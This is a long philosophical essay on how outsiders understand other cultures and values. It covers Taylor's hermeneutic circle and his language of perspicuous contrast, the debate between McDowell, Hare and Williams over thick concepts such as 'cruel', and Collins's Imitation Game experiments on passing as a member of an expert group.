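Taylor extends Searle's idea to practices that have no clear rules. For example, people who mark and count slips of paper are voting only if they distinguish a real choice from a forced one. People may not have names for the distinctions they rely on. A community with no words for "public" and "private" can still mark the difference by using one dialect at home and another in the square.

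Taylor uses "intersubjective" for the meanings that make up a practice. Each farmer brings his own wish for water to the meeting, but the villagers must already share an idea of what such a meeting is. People who share such an idea can still disagree. Taylor thinks the splits in left-wing parties are so bitter because both sides understand each other. Conversely, a child at a missionary school may come to believe in another society's ideals, but they remain abstract to her because nobody around her lives by them.

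Taylor calls a meaning common when the people who share it also know that they share it and treat it as a common point of reference. Many people may find the same kind of face attractive without knowing that others do, and perhaps only market researchers are aware of it. In Quebec, the survival of a French-speaking nation is a common meaning, because people refer to it in all their public debates and know that everyone else does too, even if they disagree about what it requires. A survey could show that most of them want their language to survive without showing that this wish is common in Taylor's sense.

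The Japanese example is simplified, as Taylor says. Villagers who insisted on unanimity in public may have bargained hard in private beforehand, and an observer who attended only the meeting would then be wrong about how they divided the water. But Taylor could reply that even these villagers had to present the result as everyone's decision, which parties to a contract do not have to do.

### Why interpretations go in a circle

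When an observer takes the old man's silence to mean that he does not yet agree, she relies on her view of the whole meeting. That view depends in turn on how she has read silences and other details. Philosophers call this the hermeneutic circle, after hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Taylor's example is shame. To explain the word, we have to mention humiliating situations and the wish to hide. But hiding out of shame is different from hiding from an armed pursuer, and we must already know what shame is to see the difference. People who grow up with the word learn all this together.

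Taylor describes two attempts to get round this difficulty. Hegel hoped for an understanding so complete that nobody could deny it. Empiricists have looked for brute data, which nobody can challenge by proposing another interpretation. In 1971 Taylor saw a new version of this empiricist hope in theories that treated intelligence as operations on machine-recognisable input. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had argued that a procedure no longer depends on intuition or interpretation if a machine can carry it out.

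Political scientists who wanted brute data counted votes and asked people whether they agreed with certain statements. Taylor grants that there is rarely doubt about whether someone has voted. But a researcher who counts votes takes the practice of voting for granted, and she has to understand something about voters before deciding which statements to show them. Her defenders reply that it doesn't matter where she got her ideas as long as the correlations she finds are real.

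Taylor answers that such a researcher cannot study what voting is, and is likely to treat her own society's practices as the background to politics everywhere. He accuses American political scientists of doing this when they compared societies by their "interest articulation" (roughly, how groups put forward their demands). By that measure, a village that worked hard to prevent factions would look politically backward.

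Taylor also rejects exact prediction as a test. Outside events interfere with human affairs as they do with the weather, and small differences between interpretations can lead to very different forecasts. Above all, people change how they understand themselves, so the words needed to describe their future may not exist yet. These are good reasons not to try to predict long-term changes, such as what religions people will follow in the next century.

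They do not rule out smaller predictions. If the old man is bargaining, an extra day of water might persuade him, but if he is waiting for the village to agree, he may find the offer insulting. An observer can test her interpretation by making the offer. She still has to recognise whether he is offended, so she has not reached brute data, but his reaction could contradict her interpretation. Taylor seems to be right that there is no way out of the circle. He also says that further evidence cannot settle some disputes between interpretations, but there are probably fewer of these than his essay suggests.

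### Changing oneself

Taylor says that someone who rejects a true theory in physics either has not seen enough evidence or cannot follow the mathematics, but that a person who rejects a true account of what people mean may be hindered by her understanding of herself. She may need to sharpen her intuitions or, more radically, to follow the advice "change yourself".

Taylor had in mind observers who equated politics with bargaining. When young Americans rebelled against their society in the 1960s, these observers could see the rebellion only as a tactic for getting a better deal or as madness. More facts about the protests would not have helped, because the observers would have interpreted them in the same way. Taylor was just as critical of would-be revolutionaries who imagined that they were in the position of Andean guerrillas or Chinese peasants.

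He did not mean that an outsider must adopt the other way of life. She may only need to live her own life in a way that lets her understand others better. Rosaldo changed somewhat like this when his wife's death led him to take the Ilongot men at their word, although he did not choose the change or take up headhunting.

However, any sect can tell doubters that they will understand once they have changed. Taylor answers that the better position is the one from which a person can understand both her own view and her opponent's, when the opponent cannot do the same. But a woman who has converted to a religion and her brother who has left it may each claim to understand both sides and say that the other never really did. Taylor admits that his argument has weight only for people already in the better position, so the siblings can't use it to find out which of them is in that position.

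### Neither their language nor ours

Taylor returned to the problem in *Understanding and Ethnocentricity*, a lecture he gave in Delhi in 1981. He asked whether a social scientist's account should prevail when it conflicts with the participants' own. According to *Questions & Answers #4*, Rothfork's teaching notes on the lecture, Taylor held that a good account must make people more understandable as agents with purposes and desires, and should normally make their actions clearer than they were to the people themselves. For instance, a Marxist historian who explains the Reformation by class interests still has to understand the theology to explain the details.

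Taylor thought outsiders tend to make one of two mistakes. The first is to treat the participants' description of themselves as beyond correction, so that nobody could show a society to be wrong or confused about anything. He attributed this view to Winch, which is a little unfair, since Winch accepted that a psychoanalyst may know a man's motive better than the man does. The second mistake is to translate everything into the observer's own terms, so that the participants are wrong wherever they differ from the observer. The anthropologist James Frazer did this when he described magic as mistaken technology.

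Both mistakes involve assuming that the outsider must describe a society either in its language or in her own. Taylor proposed a third language, a language of perspicuous contrast. As Hayashi quotes him in *Hermeneutics and the Possibility of Cross-Cultural Understanding*, this language would present the two ways of life as "alternative possibilities in relation to some human constants at work in both". The constants are things like birth, death, marriage, drought and plenty. The contrast might show that the other society's understanding of itself is distorted, or that the observer's is, or both.

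Taylor had given an example of such a language in 1971, before he had a name for it. Medieval Catholics and Puritans could describe each other only as idolaters and heretics. Historians can now describe both as taking a stance towards the sacred and say how the stances differed. Taylor noted that neither group had this vocabulary at the time. It came from studying many religions and from the detachment that followed secularisation.

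### Magic before the separation

In the lecture, Taylor considered people who dance during a drought. Frazer would have said they were trying to make it rain by a method that does not work. On the opposite view, which Taylor associated with Winch, they dance to recover their sense of what matters to them while the crops fail. Taylor suggested that people in some societies may never have separated these two purposes, and that an observer who asks which one they had is bringing in a division from her own society.

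This reading fits the Azande quite well. Evans-Pritchard wrote that witchcraft gave them a "natural philosophy" that explained misfortunes, and that their beliefs about it included values that regulated behaviour. In a modern hospital, a doctor treats the infection while a chaplain sits with the patient, and neither expects to do the other's job. On Taylor's reading, a Zande man who blew out water after the oracle had named him was performing a single act, so there is no point in asking whether it was medicine or an apology.

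The Azande did make some separations, since they blamed a potter's broken pots on his clumsiness and not on a witch. Taylor's suggestion is only about magic, so this does not refute it. It would be hard to defend if Azande had readily told an anthropologist that the water was just good manners and that something else was supposed to cure the patient.

The contrast also changes how the observer sees herself. She may have assumed that anyone who thinks clearly will distinguish controlling nature from expressing what matters. If Taylor is right, this distinction is one possibility among others, and her society did not have to make it. Taylor takes ethnocentricity to be the belief that one's own ways of acting and thinking are the only conceivable ones.

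### What technological success proves

In "Rationality" (1982), Taylor asked whether we can say that one of the two ways of life is more rational. He argued that some cultures, including the modern West, have developed theoretical understanding, an activity in which people step back from their practices and try to describe things clearly and consistently. He thought the Azande had no counterpart to this, which would explain why the contradiction about witches in a clan did not interest them. Johnston quotes much of the essay in *Theory, Rationality, and Relativism* in order to attack it.

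Taylor compared incommensurable ways of life to soccer and rugby. Nobody can play both games at once, because the rules of one forbid what the other allows, such as picking up the ball and running with it. People do not usually ask which game is right, but Taylor thought that ways of life that exclude each other do raise this question. He looked for an answer in what people can do. Every society needs to tell edible things from inedible ones, for example, so a science that improves this ability offers something that anyone has reason to want. He concluded that theoretical cultures "score successes which command the attention of atheoretical ones", and gave modern technology as an example.

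Johnston replies that Taylor has restored the outsider's privilege under another name. In her view, everyone has theories, in the sense of ways of understanding the world, but Taylor counts only the Western kind. She compares his appeal to technological success to the old argument that victory proves God was on the winning side. She points out that the Chinese used gunpowder for fireworks, and that the Amish could have modern technology but decline much of it. She also objects that Taylor says science cannot advance without producing knowledge that people could apply, but then faults the Renaissance magus because nobody had applied his. Taylor himself noticed this gap between applicable and applied knowledge and assumed that someone could close it.

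The Amish seem to be a good example of what Taylor claimed, since people can pay attention to a success without agreeing to adopt it. They have considered what modern technology would do to their community and turned much of it down. A more serious difficulty is that people pay attention to success for different reasons. A Zande father who sees a neighbour's child recover after treatment at a clinic has a reason to ask how the treatment works. But the Azande also lived under British rule, and a government can make people listen whether or not its science is good.

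If Taylor's argument works, it should work in both directions. Azande could settle a suspicion of witchcraft with a simple ritual using a mouthful of water. People in modern cities also fall ill and quarrel with their neighbours, but many of them have nothing comparable, so the Azande's success ought to command some of their attention too.

In 1971 Taylor criticised political scientists for thinking that modern people had simply got rid of illusions. In a later essay, discussed in First Things' *Theories of Modernity*, he distinguished theories that explain the modern West by the growth of reason or science from theories that treat it as a new culture with its own ideas of the person, nature and the good. Someone who holds the second kind of theory can say that modern medicine works better than Zande medicine without making modern life the standard for everything else.

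### Who decides whether a contrast is fair?

Taylor based his idea partly on the work of the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who wrote about how people understand old texts. Gadamer argued that readers inevitably bring the prejudices of their own time to a text, and that an unfamiliar text can make them notice and revise those prejudices. He described understanding as a "fusion of horizons", in which the reader's outlook merges with the text's.

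Hayashi objects that this works for old texts because the reader and the author share a tradition, and earlier readers have influenced what the new reader looks for. An anthropologist in an unfamiliar village has no such help. If she and the villagers cannot agree on what a practice means, Taylor can only advise them to keep talking. Hayashi suggests that peoples who have traded, fought and migrated for long enough might develop a shared tradition of dealing with each other. This seems plausible, but villagers who depend on a trader or an official may also learn to agree with him politely.

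The observer can also misdescribe her own way of life. Candea (2016), in *We Have Never Been Pluralist*, describes a kind of comparison, often considered basic to anthropology, in which confronting "their" concepts puts "ours" at risk. He notes that critics have long attacked the habit of contrasting some named people with "the West". Taylor's contrast is open to this criticism, because it is not obvious that modern people keep control and expression apart. For example, a woman who takes her antibiotics and also lights a candle may do both out of the same hope.

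A related worry is that the contrast uses the observer's vocabulary, but this does not by itself make it wrong or unfair. Saying that the Azande did not separate control from expression requires the concepts of control and expression, which by Taylor's own account only the observer's side has separated. Similarly, a Hindi speaker might say that English speakers group the mother's brother and the father's brother together as "uncles". She would be using her own distinction, but she would be right, and English speakers could see that she was. Her claim would be unfair only if she added that they were confused about their families.

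In *An argument for sparsity*, Zeitlyn recommends comparing societies with as little theory as possible. There could in principle be as many anthropologies as there are languages, about seven thousand, but he thinks a sparse vocabulary can make them at least partly comparable. An observer following this advice might say only that Azande blew out water after an accusation and expected the patient to recover. People on both sides could probably accept this, though it leaves out much of what Taylor wanted to explain.

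The human constants are supposed to keep a comparison from becoming arbitrary. Rothfork explains them as embodied experience. Hayashi thinks an observer can identify birth, death and drought without much interpretation, but not marriage, which is partly cultural. Lukes (2000) argues in *Different cultures, different rationalities* that trying to get the world right is central to all cultures, which would make it another candidate for a human constant. If he is right, the Zande who used a second fowl to check the oracle was engaged in a practice that every observer knows from their own culture.

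But it is harder to tell which constant a practice responds to. Hayashi says that we can see people dancing during a drought before we know what the dance means to them. A visitor to London could see that tennis players gather at Wimbledon every summer and that it often rains, but he would be wrong to connect the two. He should find out whether they still play in a dry year, just as an observer of the dance should find out whether people still dance when the rain is good.

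In *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, Levy allows that Taylor's appeal to the human condition may succeed in the case Taylor chose, but argues that it does not generalise as Taylor wanted. This is plausible. Because everyone needs to eat, better knowledge of what is edible is an improvement by anyone's standards, but the fact that everyone faces death does not settle whether a widow should remarry within a year or wear black for the rest of her life.

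### An interpreter with no way of life

Taylor assumed that the interpreter grew up within some way of life. He wrote that we understand shame because we grew up among people who shared certain meanings, and that we can understand a foreign way of life only by entering it, "if only in imagination". An interpreter does not have to live either of the lives she compares, since a historian who compares Catholics with Puritans may be neither. But she has a life of her own, in which she may or may not hold anything sacred, and the comparison may change how she lives.

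A language model can describe two ways of life side by side, but if it has no way of life of its own, it is unclear what it would compare them with. It may treat some habits of the people who wrote its training text as normal, which would at least give it something like prejudices to correct. Correcting them might be a case of what Taylor meant by changing oneself, or it might change only the sentences the model produces.

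## Understanding values one does not hold

An observer who has mapped a people's kin terms may still be unable to tell whether a nephew has treated his uncle with enough respect. "Respectful" is harder to learn than "uncle" because calling the nephew respectful both describes what he did and expresses approval of it. Philosophers call concepts like this thick. An outsider who doesn't care about what such a word describes may copy other people's use of it for a while, but it is not obvious that she could apply it to a new case.

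The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he adapted it from Geertz's "thick description", which did not have to involve any evaluation. Williams's examples included treachery, brutality and courage. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate a thing without describing it in much detail. A thick concept gives people reasons to act, but whether it applies also depends on the facts. *Williams on ethics, knowledge and reflection* illustrates this with infidelity. To call someone unfaithful is to condemn them, but the accuser has to withdraw the charge if it turns out that the accused never broke an agreement.

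### McDowell's outsider

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell described kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. A kind person acts kindly because she is aware that the situation calls for it, and McDowell counted this awareness as knowledge. He contrasted her with a lioness defending her cubs, who acts from instinct and whom we call courageous only in a loose sense.

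Two years later he used an imaginary outsider to argue against non-cognitivism, roughly the view that value judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, quotes the passage at length and reconstructs the reasoning. Applied to the word "brave", it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that using "brave" involves two separate things, detecting some feature that an act has whatever anyone thinks of it, and approving of acts with that feature. Then the feature alone settles which acts are brave.
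2. An outsider could therefore learn to detect the feature and predict which new acts people will call brave, without even trying to understand why they admire them.
3. For at least some concepts of this kind, she could not do that. The acts may have nothing in common that anyone could state without evaluating them.
4. So in those concepts, describing and approving are not two separate things.

McDowell wrote that "there need be no difficulty" about an outsider predicting how a community uses a word without admiring what the community admires. The outsider he describes fails to predict this because she makes no attempt to see things as the community does.

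The third step is the controversial one. It rests on a claim philosophers call shapelessness, which McDowell supported with Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Blomberg thinks this was unwise, because Wittgenstein's example of the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 shows that past use does not fix future use for any word, including "red". If so, an outsider could go wrong even where there is a plain descriptive feature to detect. But McDowell needs a reason to think that words like "brave" are harder for outsiders than words like "red".

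R. M. Hare, a non-cognitivist and one of McDowell's main targets, thought the third step was false. He imagined being a hard-bitten person who recognises the qualities that others call kind but does not value them. If he met somebody with very similar qualities, he thought he could easily predict that people who value kindness would call this person kind too. Blomberg answers that Hare assumes what he needs to prove, because McDowell's point was that the new person may resemble people already called kind only in ways that somebody who sees the point of kindness can pick out.

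Blomberg concludes that both sides rely on an intuition about an observer nobody has met. He adds that Hare has more to prove, because Hare's claim covers every thick concept and McDowell needs only one exception.

### A rule for cruelty

Suppose an outsider in a small town hears people call several acts cruel: a boy kicked a dog, a guard beat a prisoner, and a girl pinched her baby brother until he cried. She concludes that an act is cruel if someone knowingly causes pain to another who has not agreed to it. The rule fits every case she has heard so far but gets the next four wrong.

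| New case | Her rule | The town's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A father pulls a pin out of his small daughter's heel while she screams at him to stop | Cruel | Not cruel |
| A woman gently breaks off her engagement, knowing that the man will be heartbroken | Cruel | Not cruel |
| Students invite a lonely classmate to a party so that they can laugh at him, and he goes home happy, having noticed nothing | Not cruel | Cruel |
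| A nurse hears a patient begging for water and carries on reading her magazine | Not cruel | Cruel |

The pin example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, and Nate Jackson retells it in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016). The father would have used a painless method if there had been one. Dancy argued that pain, which usually counts against an act, does not count against this one.

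The outsider can try to repair her rule by exempting pain that benefits the sufferer. That exemption covers the pin but not the engagement, and it excuses a man who beats his son for the boy's own good. If she adds that laughing at people is cruel, she will condemn the friends who tease a bride at her wedding. Adding that it is cruel not to relieve suffering would make her condemn anyone who walks past a charity collecting tin without giving.

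A woman from the town might tell the outsider that cruel people treat somebody's suffering or humiliation as if it did not matter. This rule covers all four cases, but to use it the outsider has to know how much attention a person's suffering deserves, which is what she hoped the rule would tell her. The philosopher Philippa Foot's account of rudeness, that it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, would leave her with the same difficulty, because she would still have to find out what shows respect in that town.

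These cases show how a simple rule can fail, but a longer rule might succeed. Many non-evaluative words, such as "game", are also hard to define. Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist who disagrees with Hare, accepts that some concepts, such as "funny" and "gross", are shapeless. But he thinks "cruel" and "courageous" do have a descriptive shape. People usually call someone courageous for overcoming dangers that would daunt others, and Blackburn observes that such a concept is easier to teach. If he is right, our outsider could eventually find a workable rule for what people call cruel and still be unable to tell what they would find funny.

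Even if the outsider failed completely, that would not prove that "cruel" cannot be divided into descriptive and evaluative parts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that calling a distribution "just" means that it is good because of certain features of the distribution, without specifying which ones. On their analysis the concept has two parts, but an outsider still has to make evaluative judgements to find out which features count. Whether the concept can be divided matters a great deal to non-cognitivists, but the outsider's task stays much the same, since either way she has to learn what the people she is studying think makes a distribution good.

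### Williams's observer

Williams agreed that a person can't learn a thick concept while ignoring its point, and he was more explicit about how an outsider could succeed. He wrote that an insightful observer can anticipate how people will use a concept "without actually sharing the values of the people who use it", but the observer has to grasp the concept's evaluative point in imagination. Williams later called this the ethnographic stance.

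Neither Williams nor McDowell thinks an outsider has to adopt a community's values to judge new cases, but both think she needs to understand why its members care. They seem to disagree more than they do because McDowell describes an outsider who does not try to understand this, while Williams describes one who tries and succeeds.

*Internalism from the ethnographic stance* (Queloz 2024) brings together Williams's later remarks on the subject. A fieldworker who can "imagine, improvise, enact and respond appropriately" has internalised the reasons of the people he lives with without adopting them as his own. Similarly, an actor can take on Menelaus's rage for an evening without being angry with anyone. This ability depends on coming to know a great deal about the people concerned, and Williams denied that it was a kind of telepathy.

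Understanding values one does not hold takes so much knowledge partly because people's values often do not appear in their own reasoning. A generous man who gives away his coat thinks about how cold the other man is. His generosity affects what he notices, so he does not need to describe it, even to himself. If he were mainly thinking about how generous he was being, Williams would call it moral self-indulgence. An outsider who asks why he gave the coat away will hear about the cold, and may mistake his generosity for a rule about coats. Queloz points out that an outsider can't rely on having the same motives, and so needs a much more explicit picture of them than the generous man does.

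Blomberg doubts that Williams's position is clear, and asks what exactly an observer has if she neither shares the values nor has found a purely descriptive substitute for the concept. The example of the cook in the kosher kitchen gives part of an answer. She uses Jewish dietary law to decide what the kitchen may serve, but not what she may eat at home. Evans-Pritchard's lapses into thinking of witchcraft show that an observer can fail to maintain this separation, though he recognised them as lapses.

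It is harder to say whether the observer has to feel anything. According to Queloz, Williams thought that she feels her way into the other perspective until its concerns resonate with her. Geertz thought that fieldworkers could manage without this. The cook can too, because dietary law has explicit rules and a rabbi to interpret them, but there are no such rules or interpreter for the word "cruel". Someone who had been the butt of a joke at school would probably see at once that the students' party was cruel, like the beating and the kicking of the dog. Someone who had never minded being laughed at would have to work it out from what she knew about people who do mind. Williams's argument establishes that she would have to understand what they mind about it, but not that she would fail.

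### Is there a pattern to learn?

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave a different argument against shapelessness. Their opponents were moral particularists such as Dancy, who doubt that general principles connect descriptions of acts with moral verdicts. The paper begins with an example in which each new piece of descriptive information changes our verdict. We hear that someone broke a promise, and we think it was wrong. Then we hear that breaking it was the only way to save a life, and we change our minds. When we hear that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict.

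They argued that people learn moral concepts from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If the examples had nothing in common, there would be nothing to learn from them, and it would be a mystery how people apply the concepts to new cases in much the same way. The examples must therefore share a pattern, even if nobody can put it into words. The same argument applies to thick concepts, because a child hears a limited number of things called cruel before she starts using the word herself.

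In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy had already answered a charge of this kind. He accepted that people may learn moral concepts from instances but denied that the instances must be alike in a way that only a believer in general principles can allow. Blomberg reports that Dancy appealed to connectionist models, networks of simple units that learn to classify examples without an explicit rule. He also appealed to the theory that people classify things by how closely they resemble a typical example. Neither process requires all the examples to share a feature.

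This is a good reply to anyone who thinks learners need a definition. It is less effective against Jackson, Pettit and Smith, who could say that a trained network's settings amount to a pattern because they determine how it will classify any case it receives. If they are right, the dispute is partly about whether a pattern too complicated for anyone to state should count.

Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication* defends particularism against these three philosophers and also rejects a second argument of theirs, which starts from the idea that a concept applies to things because of how they are. This idea might not be enough. If one act is cruel and another is not, they must differ in some other way, but the same difference need not separate every cruel act from every act that is not cruel. Blackburn relies on this to explain how a shapeless concept can still be used consistently. He thinks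 it should worry us if we react differently to two cases and cannot find any difference between them, but he does not require everything we react to in one way to be of one descriptive kind.

Even if there is a pattern, an outsider who has only the examples may not find it. Suppose acts differed in just five yes-or-no respects, such as whether anyone felt pain and whether the person agreed to it. There would be 2⁵ = 32 kinds of act. If the outsider has heard verdicts on 20 of them, she can sort the other 12 in 2¹² = 4,096 ways that all fit what she has heard. A child who has heard the same 20 verdicts has no more logical basis for choosing among these ways. But she will probably go on as the adults do, because she already dislikes pain and humiliation, which makes some ways of continuing seem natural to her.

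Children learn the word "funny" from a limited number of jokes and accidents, so by the argument from patterns there must be a pattern to learn. But they learn it partly by laughing. The things people find funny may have nothing in common except that they amuse people, and a learner who has never laughed has less to go on than a child given the same examples. The argument shows only that examples are enough for learners who respond roughly as their teachers do.

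A learner who is not amused may still succeed. She can study what makes audiences laugh, ask people to explain jokes to her, and notice which jokes get no laughs. More verdicts would rule out many of the 4,096 possibilities, and an explanation from someone in the town might rule out most of them at once. McDowell's argument does not count against her, because she is doing what his outsider declined to do. A language model's training text likewise contains people's explanations and complaints as well as their verdicts, and researchers can measure how well the model predicts new verdicts.

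### From understanding to authority

An outsider who could predict every verdict a community reached might still not know when its members were wrong. Foot and the American philosopher Michael Thompson hold that the standard for goodness in human beings depends on the kind of life humans live. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats with the others but never joins the hunt is defective as a wolf. People depend on each other's word, so a person who breaks promises whenever it suits him has a comparable defect, even if most people do the same. *Reading for August*, a reader's summary of Thompson's work, explains that on his view this standard does not come from empirical biology, and that we know it *a priori*, meaning without relying on observation. A zoologist can describe how wolves live without being one, and an anthropologist lives a human life, though not the villagers' life. A nonhuman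 observer could presumably learn about humans as the zoologist learns about wolves, but if Thompson is right, it would lack a kind of knowledge about human life that every villager has.

Whichever account of goodness is correct, knowing a community's verdicts is different from knowing whether they are right. Suppose a village wrongly believes that a woman has broken her marriage agreement. An observer who is good at predicting verdicts will say that the villagers will call her unfaithful, while one who understands infidelity and knows the facts will say that she was not. As the first observer gets better at predicting verdicts, the predictions reproduce the villagers' mistakes more accurately. The second observer can correct the villagers using only values they already hold, because they too think that infidelity requires a broken agreement.

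A community can also be mistaken in using a concept at all. Many people have this doubt about "chaste" and "blasphemous". A woman who grew up in a strict village may know exactly which dresses her neighbours will call unchaste, and still believe they should stop judging women this way. She and her neighbours are equally able to apply the word, so skill with it does not show who is right. Foot would presumably ask whether human beings need chastity to live well. Taylor would want to compare the village with places where people manage without the concept, and to hear what the villagers thought of those places.

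Williams saw a further obstacle to correcting people from outside. He imagined a hyper-traditional society whose members use only thick concepts and never ask whether their ways of judging are good. The philosopher Allan Gibbard invented "gopa", a term of praise that such a society might use and that has no equivalent in our language. A visitor might think that a gopa act is not good. Williams would say she has not contradicted the people who called it gopa, because "good" belongs to a kind of reflection they do not engage in. Some philosophers reply that nobody can grasp a term of praise without some idea of goodness. If they are right, the visitor and the society's members do disagree.

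Williams also thought that reflection could destroy knowledge. People who begin to ask whether gopa acts are good may no longer be able to use the word as they did, and so lose the knowledge they had through it. The visitor could cause this loss just by asking them that question, whatever they answered.

Williams thought that people can take advice about thick concepts. Someone who is told that his plan would be cowardly may discover something about it, and some people are better than others at noticing such things. Williams doubted that there are similar advisers about right and wrong. Few of us would conclude that abortion is wrong because a qualified professor said so, if we had not understood the professor's argument. An outsider who has learned what a community means by "cowardly" could therefore tell one of its members something true about his plan that he had overlooked. If she also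 tells him that he ought not to carry it out, she should give him reasons he can assess for himself, as should a fellow member of his community.

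## Testing whether the outsider has understood

An outsider who tells a villager that his plan is cowardly needs to know what the villagers mean by the word. Her own confidence is poor evidence that she does. Renato Rosaldo saw headhunting as a kind of exchange, and learned that he was wrong only when an Ilongot friend told him.

### Asking the participants

Rosaldo's friend applied a standard that the linguist and anthropologist Edward Sapir had set out in a 1927 essay, *The Unconscious Patterning of Behavior in Society*. Sapir invited doubters to write a painstaking report of a religious ceremony in a culture they did not know. He thought a skilful writer might produce a picturesque account but would have almost no chance of describing the events in terms "intelligible and acceptable to the natives themselves".

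Participants can understand an account of their actions and still reject it. If Marvin Harris had told the farmers of southern India that they were starving their male calves, they would have understood him and presumably denied it. Their denial would not have shown that he was wrong. But if participants cannot recognise their own ceremony at all in an observer's description, she has probably failed to report what they take themselves to be doing.

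Acceptance can also mislead, because people may agree with a visitor out of politeness, because she brings medicine, or because her account flatters them. An officeholder in Gellner's imaginary society would accept a report that his "bobility" made him brave and generous. As a precaution, the observer can offer people an account she believes is false. If they agree with that too, their agreement with the account she believes is weak evidence. Rosaldo had reason to trust his friend's opinion because the friend had been willing to disagree with him.

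### Behaving acceptably

Ward Goodenough, who had studied kinship on Truk, described a more demanding standard in 1957. He wrote that a society's culture consists of whatever one has to know or believe "in order to operate in a manner acceptable to ...". To meet this standard, an outsider has to judge new situations as they come up, without time to consult her notes. She also needs to know things that perhaps nobody can tell her, such as how long to sit in silence before stating her business.

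However, people often excuse mistakes in a guest that they would not excuse in a relative. Malinowski thought the villagers of Omarakana tolerated him partly because he gave them tobacco. If people correct a fieldworker less often in her second year, she may be making fewer mistakes, or they may have stopped bothering to correct her. Goodenough also required that a person be able to act acceptably in any role that members of the society accept for one another. A fieldworker never gets to try most of these roles, so she may behave well as a guest but have no idea how to behave as a bride or as the bride's father-in-law.

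Someone who behaves badly may still understand the rules. A man who sets out to insult his father-in-law, for example, has to know what his father-in-law will find insulting. People can also follow rules they don't care about, like the cook in the kosher kitchen, who follows dietary law at work without feeling bound by it.

### Passing for a participant

Harry Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans test outsiders by asking them to pass for members of a group. They use a version of the party game that the mathematician Alan Turing adapted in 1950 to ask whether machines can think. In their Imitation Game, a judge from the group puts written questions to two people. One is another member, who answers naturally, and the other is an outsider, who tries to answer as a member would. The outsider passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

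Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, used the game to test Collins's idea of interactional expertise, or fluency without practical skill. They began with colour-blind people because, as Collins is quoted as saying on the business website Anecdote, these people had spent their whole lives "immersed in a community talking about color". If talk is enough, a judge with normal colour vision should not be able to tell a colour-blind person from someone who sees colours normally.

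People without perfect pitch made a good comparison. Someone with perfect pitch can name a note without hearing a reference note first. Few people can do this, and the rest of us rarely hear them talk about it, so someone who pretends to have perfect pitch should give himself away when a judge who has it asks what it is like.

As the researchers expected, judges could not tell a group's members from people who had lived surrounded by the group's talk, but they could tell members from people who had not. The second result makes the first more convincing. Judges may fail to spot a pretender simply because they ask questions that reveal little, but the judges who asked about pitch played the same game and did spot the pretenders.

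In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) describe a harder case, in which they tested whether people blind from a very early age could pass as sighted in conversation. They hoped to find the point at which talk was no longer enough, and were surprised when they did not. Sighted people had much more trouble passing as blind, and Cardiff University reported that they succeeded only about 15 per cent of the time. Blind people hear the sighted talk all day, but most sighted people have spent very little time listening to the blind.

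These experiments also show that passing the test is no evidence that someone shares the experience being discussed. A colour-blind man who passes still can't see the difference between two colours that look obviously different to the judge. He has learned, without that experience, what people say about the colours, when they say it and what follows from it. He also has to use a good deal of judgement, since he must answer questions he has not met before.

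A test result may also be a poor guide to what talk alone can teach. Collins and Evans point out that someone who fails may have had too little conversation with the group, and someone who passes may have picked up some of the practice. Most of their results compare pass rates across groups, so they do not show how well any one person understands. To examine one person's understanding, Collins had to take the test himself.

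### Collins among the physicists

A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them. *Another hoax in physics?* (Rivelles, 2006) reprints some of the questions. One was whether a radio wave could affect a detector in the same way as a gravitational wave if the detector's end mirrors carried equal and opposite electric charges. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's.

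Accounts of the verdicts differ. In Collins (2016), *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, seven judges could not tell who the physicist was and two thought it was Collins. UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006), which summarised a report in *Nature*, gives the same figures. But Rivelles wrote that seven judges chose Collins, one chose the real physicist and one was undecided. In *faking versus making*, a retelling from twenty years later, all but one of the judges chose Collins.

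The seven judges' indecision shows only that they could find nothing in the answers to tell the two men apart. If they had chosen Collins, they would have found his answers more like a physicist's than the physicist's own. The organisers had also left out some things that might have helped the judges decide. According to Collins and Evans, the organisers banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate, and edited out obvious signs of style. Collins could not do the calculations, and the test did not require him to.

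In 2015 Collins tried a more informative version. A physicist set eight new questions, and nine people answered them: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew something of his work. Markers who didn't know who had written the answers gave each one between one and four points, so totals could range from 8 to 32. The table gives the average totals from two of the groups of markers.

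| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above physicists from outside the specialty. The social scientists in the right-hand column, who did not know the field, gave everybody about the same mark. Most readers of a book about the Azande are like those social scientists. A confident and detailed account will convince them whether or not its author has understood anything, so their approval is a poor test of understanding.

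Collins also marked the answers himself, and learned more from his mistakes than from his score. The second question was about which kinds of noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Collins thought he had got it right and the physicists had all got it wrong. After many enquiries, he found that his answer had been correct ten years earlier, when he was spending much more time with them. Physicists then worried that wind would change the density of the air around a detector, and so change the air's gravitational pull on the mirrors. They had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more, and he had missed the change. An outsider can pass a test one year and be out of date a few years later, because the participants' views have changed.

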